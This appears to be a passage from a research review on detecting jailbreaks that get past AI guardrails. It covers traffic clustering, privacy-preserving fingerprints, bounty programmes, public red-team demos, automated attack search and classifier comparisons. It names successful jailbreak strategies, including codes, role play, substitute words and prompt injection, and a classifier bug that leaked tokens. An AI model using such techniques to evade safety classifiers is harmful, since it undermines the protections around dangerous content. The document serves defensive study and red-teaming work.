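Providers could make future reports much more informative by adding a few details about each case: which tool raised the first alert, how the classifiers had scored the account's conversations until then, and how long the activity had gone on. Readers could then see in how many cases the classifiers had confidently scored harmful conversations as harmless.

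### Who may read approved traffic?

Nearly all approved traffic is harmless, and much of it is private. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained information that could identify a person or a specific group. Summarising the conversations reduced this to about 1.5%. Their automated checker found no private information in the final cluster descriptions.

In an ordinary run, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes clusters whose descriptions contain private details. The minimum size protects privacy but makes attacks harder to find, because one person testing a private exploit would form a small cluster. Anthropic therefore drops both steps when it runs Clio for safety. A small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically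 based on a cluster.

Anthropic excludes certain accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data. Misuse through those accounts wouldn't show up in Clio, however good its clustering. Jin and colleagues argue that providers and users should agree in advance on when staff may inspect conversations.

Privacy rules can also stop one part of a company from warning another. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe this problem at companies such as Microsoft, where they work. A business assistant and a consumer chatbot may have separate rules about data, so when one detects an attack, its staff can't send the prompt to the other. BinaryShield sends a fingerprint instead:

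1. Replace names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. Convert the text to an embedding.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, writing 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. Flip each bit at random with probability 1/(e^α + 1).

The other service fingerprints its own past prompts in the same way and counts how many bits of each fingerprint differ from the one it received. If few enough differ, it treats the two prompts as related. It reports back only the number of matches.

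The constant α controls the balance between privacy and accuracy. Gill and colleagues mixed paraphrased attacks with harmless WildChat prompts, 50,000 prompts in all, and searched for each attack's counterpart:

| α | Bits flipped | Counterpart ranked first | Counterpart in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 44.1% | 64.9% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62.4% | 82.8% |
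| 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary embeddings | None | 86.0% | 96.6% |

With α set to 2 and 100,000 prompts, the right match came first 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings. Searching for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds instead of 14.5.

These results show that fingerprints can rank prompts well, but a service also has to decide whether the top-ranked prompt is a match at all. In a test with equal numbers of related attack pairs and unrelated harmless pairs, Gill and colleagues report a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95 on paraphrased attacks. Those figures imply that about 8% of the unrelated pairs counted as matches. At that rate, comparing one fingerprint with a million harmless prompts would produce about 80,000 false matches. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false matches but miss more paraphrases.

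The privacy protection is also weaker than it sounds. With 768 bits and α at 2, the noise flips about 92 bits, while two random fingerprints differ in about 384. Somebody who obtained a fingerprint could therefore check a guess at the original prompt by running the guess through the first three steps and counting the bits that differ. The noise makes an unknown prompt harder to reconstruct, but it does little to hide one that somebody can guess. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attempts to reconstruct prompts.

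BinaryShield can search for an attack only after some service has flagged the prompt. Its main use is to look for the same attack in traffic that other services have already approved, where it could find attacks they confidently missed without anyone reading the rest of the traffic. The tests used paraphrases that kept the attack's original purpose, so they don't show whether a fingerprint would match the same exploit with a different payload.

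### Estimating how many attacks nobody found

All these records cover only attacks that somebody found. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a kind of behaviour is absent. So if a provider reports ten new attacks one year and five the next, its guardrail may have improved, or attackers may have become better at hiding.

Ecologists who can't count all the animals in a forest face a similar problem, and a standard method of theirs would give a rough answer here. Suppose boundary sampling finds n₁ attacks in a month's traffic, clustering finds n₂, and m attacks appear on both lists. If the two methods work independently and every attack is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

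N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

If boundary sampling found 30 attacks and clustering found 40, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two methods together found 58, so about 42 would remain. But some attacks are harder to find than others. If the same month also contained 50 one-off attacks that scored as confidently harmless, both methods would probably miss them, and the estimate would still be about 100. Providers that recorded which method found each attack could use the formula to estimate roughly how many findable attacks remain, but they would learn very little about attacks that both methods are bad at finding.

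Reading conversations at random avoids this blind spot but requires far more labels. If reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one approved conversation in 10,000 is an attack, they would have to read about 30,000 and find none. If Anthropic's figure of 10% is typical, about 3,000 of those conversations would contain information that could identify a person or a specific group. Reviewers would also have to recognise every attack they read, including those that look like ordinary requests.

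## What red teams, bounties and automated search have found

Boundary sampling and embedding clustering both look for attacks in traffic, so reviewers can discover an attack only after someone has used it on the service. A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, can find the attack first, sometimes before the system is released. Some companies also run bounties, which pay outsiders for the attacks they report. A report explains what the attacker did, so the provider can learn about an attack the guardrail confidently missed as easily as one it narrowly missed.

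### A bounty and a public demo

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's early, overly strict prototype through a bounty on the platform HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 a report. An answer counted if it had at least half the harmful detail that a model without safety training gave.

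The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. No report answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, but none answered more than five when answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was close to harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sampling near the boundary would have done little to find that bug, because the classifier had made the right decision.

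Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the programme's queries against models with fewer defences. Even the model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much. Safety training reduced the share to about 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore account for the large drop from 14%, but most attempts would have failed without them.

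In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got at least one answer spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

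The most successful strategies included codes, role play, substitute words and prompt injection, all already well known. Codes worked even though Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block attempts to set one up, so training a guardrail against a technique doesn't ensure that it blocks every version.

The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update them in normal use.

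### Four versions of the guardrail

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems using similar bounties, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
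|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks found in the first system took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the participants' estimates, and the one found in the second took 100 hours. About 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version revealed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

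The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 50%. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is better. The last three systems all use them, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate.

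For the last two systems, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. The better guidance could have raised the number of vulnerabilities found, and the lower pay for narrower jailbreaks could have reduced it.

The bounty for the third system had no winners, but experts working outside it did find universal jailbreaks in the system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty with no winners shows that its participants failed in the time they spent, and people with more skill or better tools may still succeed.

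### How much harm an attack allows

A jailbreak that gets past a guardrail may also make the model worse at answering. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the older guardrails using difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

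The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Added capability counts most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating however easily it spreads. The scale is a draft, open for comment until 21 December 2026.

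A shared scale would help a team decide which reports to act on first. It would be less useful for comparing ways of finding attacks, because none of the four scores records whether the attack was new or how confidently the guardrail allowed it.

### Can a machine find new kinds of attack?

Language models can produce attacks far faster than people can, but many of the results resemble the examples they start from. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, measured this by scoring success and novelty separately. Their target was a public classifier of toxic comments, and they used forum comments in five categories, including threats and insults. For each category, they took 25 toxic comments from outside it, had several methods rewrite them, and calculated three percentages:

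- success, the share of rewritten comments that the classifier called harmless
- novelty, the share that belonged to the withheld category, according to a language model
- both at once

The table compares two of the methods. Polyjuice makes small changes to a comment, such as adding a negation or swapping phrases. Discover-Adapt prompts a language model to name a kind of toxicity and then rewrite the comment to fit it.

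| Withheld category | Method | Success | Novelty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity | Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Attacks on identity | Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |
| Threats | Polyjuice | 48.6% | 13.2% | 5.4% |
| Threats | Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 14.0% | 2.6% |

No method reached 6% on both measures for any category. Polyjuice often fooled the classifier, but its outputs mostly stayed in the original categories, since small changes to an insult usually produce another insult. Discover-Adapt sometimes only paraphrased the comment, or did not carry out its plan when the new category had little to do with the original. It found more attacks on identity when it used the model's general list of toxic categories than when it took categories from the comment itself.

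Even 5% may be too high. Replacing words with synonyms apparently moved 34% of comments into the obscene category, although people had labelled none of the originals as obscene. Synonyms are unlikely to have changed so many comments that much. More likely, the model that judged novelty made mistakes, as it was right only 76–86% of the time when the team checked it. The samples were also small, so 5% means only two or three comments out of 50.

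"New" had a narrow meaning in this test too. Lal and colleagues withheld a category from the starting comments, but the classifier they attacked may well have trained on similar material. The categories also describe what a comment contains, which is closer to a payload than to an exploit, so an automated search could do badly on this test and still find new ways to disguise old requests.

In 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran a much larger search, described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and combined them automatically, trying 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts on each of four models. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

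| Model | Universal, from random search | Universal, from expert-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance mattered more than the number of attempts. The guided search found several times as many universal jailbreaks on both vulnerable models with half the attempts. But the 448 found on Grok may not all be separate weaknesses, because many could share the same effective ingredient. All the ingredients were public, so the search measured how well models resist recombinations of known techniques. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

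Song and colleagues' collection of multi-turn attacks, also from 2026, was similarly limited because two familiar techniques made up most of it. Neither project repeated Lal and colleagues' test, so the results can't show whether automated search has become better at finding new kinds of attack. A useful follow-up would withhold a technique from the generator's examples and instructions, then count how many successful attacks used it.

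### Many blocked attempts before one success

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the most robust deployed defences. Automated searches can send a very large number of requests, so a provider that judges each one separately ignores much of the evidence. After its public demo, Anthropic suggested that it could monitor users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them more closely, and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness.

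A rough calculation shows why this could work. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.05% of requests at random, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests will get 0.5 flags on average, and only about one such user in 5,800 will get five or more. Someone trying out attacks could easily get five in an afternoon. In practice, wrongful flags aren't random, and a chemistry teacher might set off the guardrail every week, so repeated flags justify an investigation but not an automatic ban.

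Cunningham and colleagues used a similar pattern to separate red-teamers from people using the bounty's free access for other things. They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, a threshold a hundred times the rate at which the production system flagged ordinary traffic. This filter would have removed any attackers with fewer refusals, so the result doesn't show that every attacker stands out so clearly. Bounty participants also had little reason to avoid refusals, whereas a real attacker might make fewer attempts or spread them over several accounts. Clustering blocked requests from all accounts could help connect those attempts.

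Repeated blocks can also lead reviewers to an attack that got through. If an attacker succeeds on the fortieth attempt, the first 39 are in the log of blocked requests, and reviewers can read what the same account sent next. They would find the successful attempt even if the guardrail had scored it as harmless. An attacker who had developed the exploit on another company's chatbot would not leave this series of blocked requests.

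### From a report to the traffic

Reported attacks can improve boundary sampling by giving the classifier labelled examples. In Dasgupta's four-group example, a learner that started with one labelled attack from the neglected second group would have placed its first cut-off further left and eventually reached the best one. Similarly, once a guardrail has been trained on a red team's report, variants of the reported attack that used to score as confidently harmless may score close to the threshold, where reviewers will see them.

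Cunningham and colleagues used red-team results as both training and test data. They trained classifiers on exchanges from some participants and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from other participants. Splitting the data by participant is better than splitting exchanges at random, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. They also set the threshold of an early first-stage classifier so that it flagged the vast majority of their internal red-team examples.

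The 7,000 exchanges also gave some support to using a committee. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped the most attacks. Reviewers could therefore look for conversations on which the probe and the classifier disagree. In the production system, though, the second classifier scores only the traffic that the probe escalates, so engineers would have to run it on a sample of the rest to find attacks that the probe confidently misses.

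Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, government bodies, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, according to a company statement in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then reported a potential jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* describes how the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model in June 2026, days after its launch. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive security work.

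The model returned on 1 July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that a retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is the company's own figure and covers only that technique. The experiments on withheld attacks suggest that the classifier would probably also block close variants but might not block unrelated attacks.

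A team can also search its past approved traffic for earlier uses of a reported attack, as it can with an exploit from a forum. A red team's report has the advantage that it may arrive before the exploit becomes public.

A provider can only run a search like this on conversations it has kept. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which it says allows it to research and mitigate jailbreaks. If somebody had used a private exploit twice a week for six months before a red team reported it, only about nine of the 52 uses would still be in the records. Longer retention would reveal more uses, but the provider would also have to keep more private conversations.

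If a search finds nothing, the exploit may be unused or the embedding may have grouped conversations by topic. Engineers could check using a bounty report on a universal jailbreak, which contains the same exploit with eight or ten different questions. They could hide all but one of those conversations among ordinary approved traffic, search with the remaining one, and see how highly the others rank. If ordinary chemistry questions rank above them, the embedding is matching the topic of the questions, not the exploit. Engineers could also use the hidden conversations to test whether boundary sampling or clustering finds them first. These tests would fit Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which lists testing the company's monitoring systems among its aims.

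### Rules, rewards and missing results

The results of organised attacks depend heavily on the target questions. In the first Anthropic bounty, the hardest question had successful answers in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A different set of ten questions could have made the same guardrail look much stronger or weaker. Participants also had no reason to explore subjects that weren't on the list, and they could stop improving an answer once it had half the detail of one from an unguarded model.

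Some bounty rules exclude whole types of attack. OpenAI's public safety bounty doesn't accept jailbreaks, which the company handles through occasional private campaigns on particular harms (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). The bounty also excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known. This sensibly avoids paying for the same report repeatedly, but it means the bounty can't show how common well-known attacks are. Anthropic's standing programme is for universal jailbreaks, so someone who finds a narrow but serious one has less reason to report it there.

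The public record is also incomplete. Companies can choose which red-team exercises to publish, and an attacker with a working exploit may earn more by keeping it than by claiming a bounty. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute says that outsiders struggle to follow developments because companies' safety reports, academic papers and social media posts often suggest different conclusions. His institute has found successful jailbreaks for every model it has tested, although some safeguards now take more time and expertise to break.
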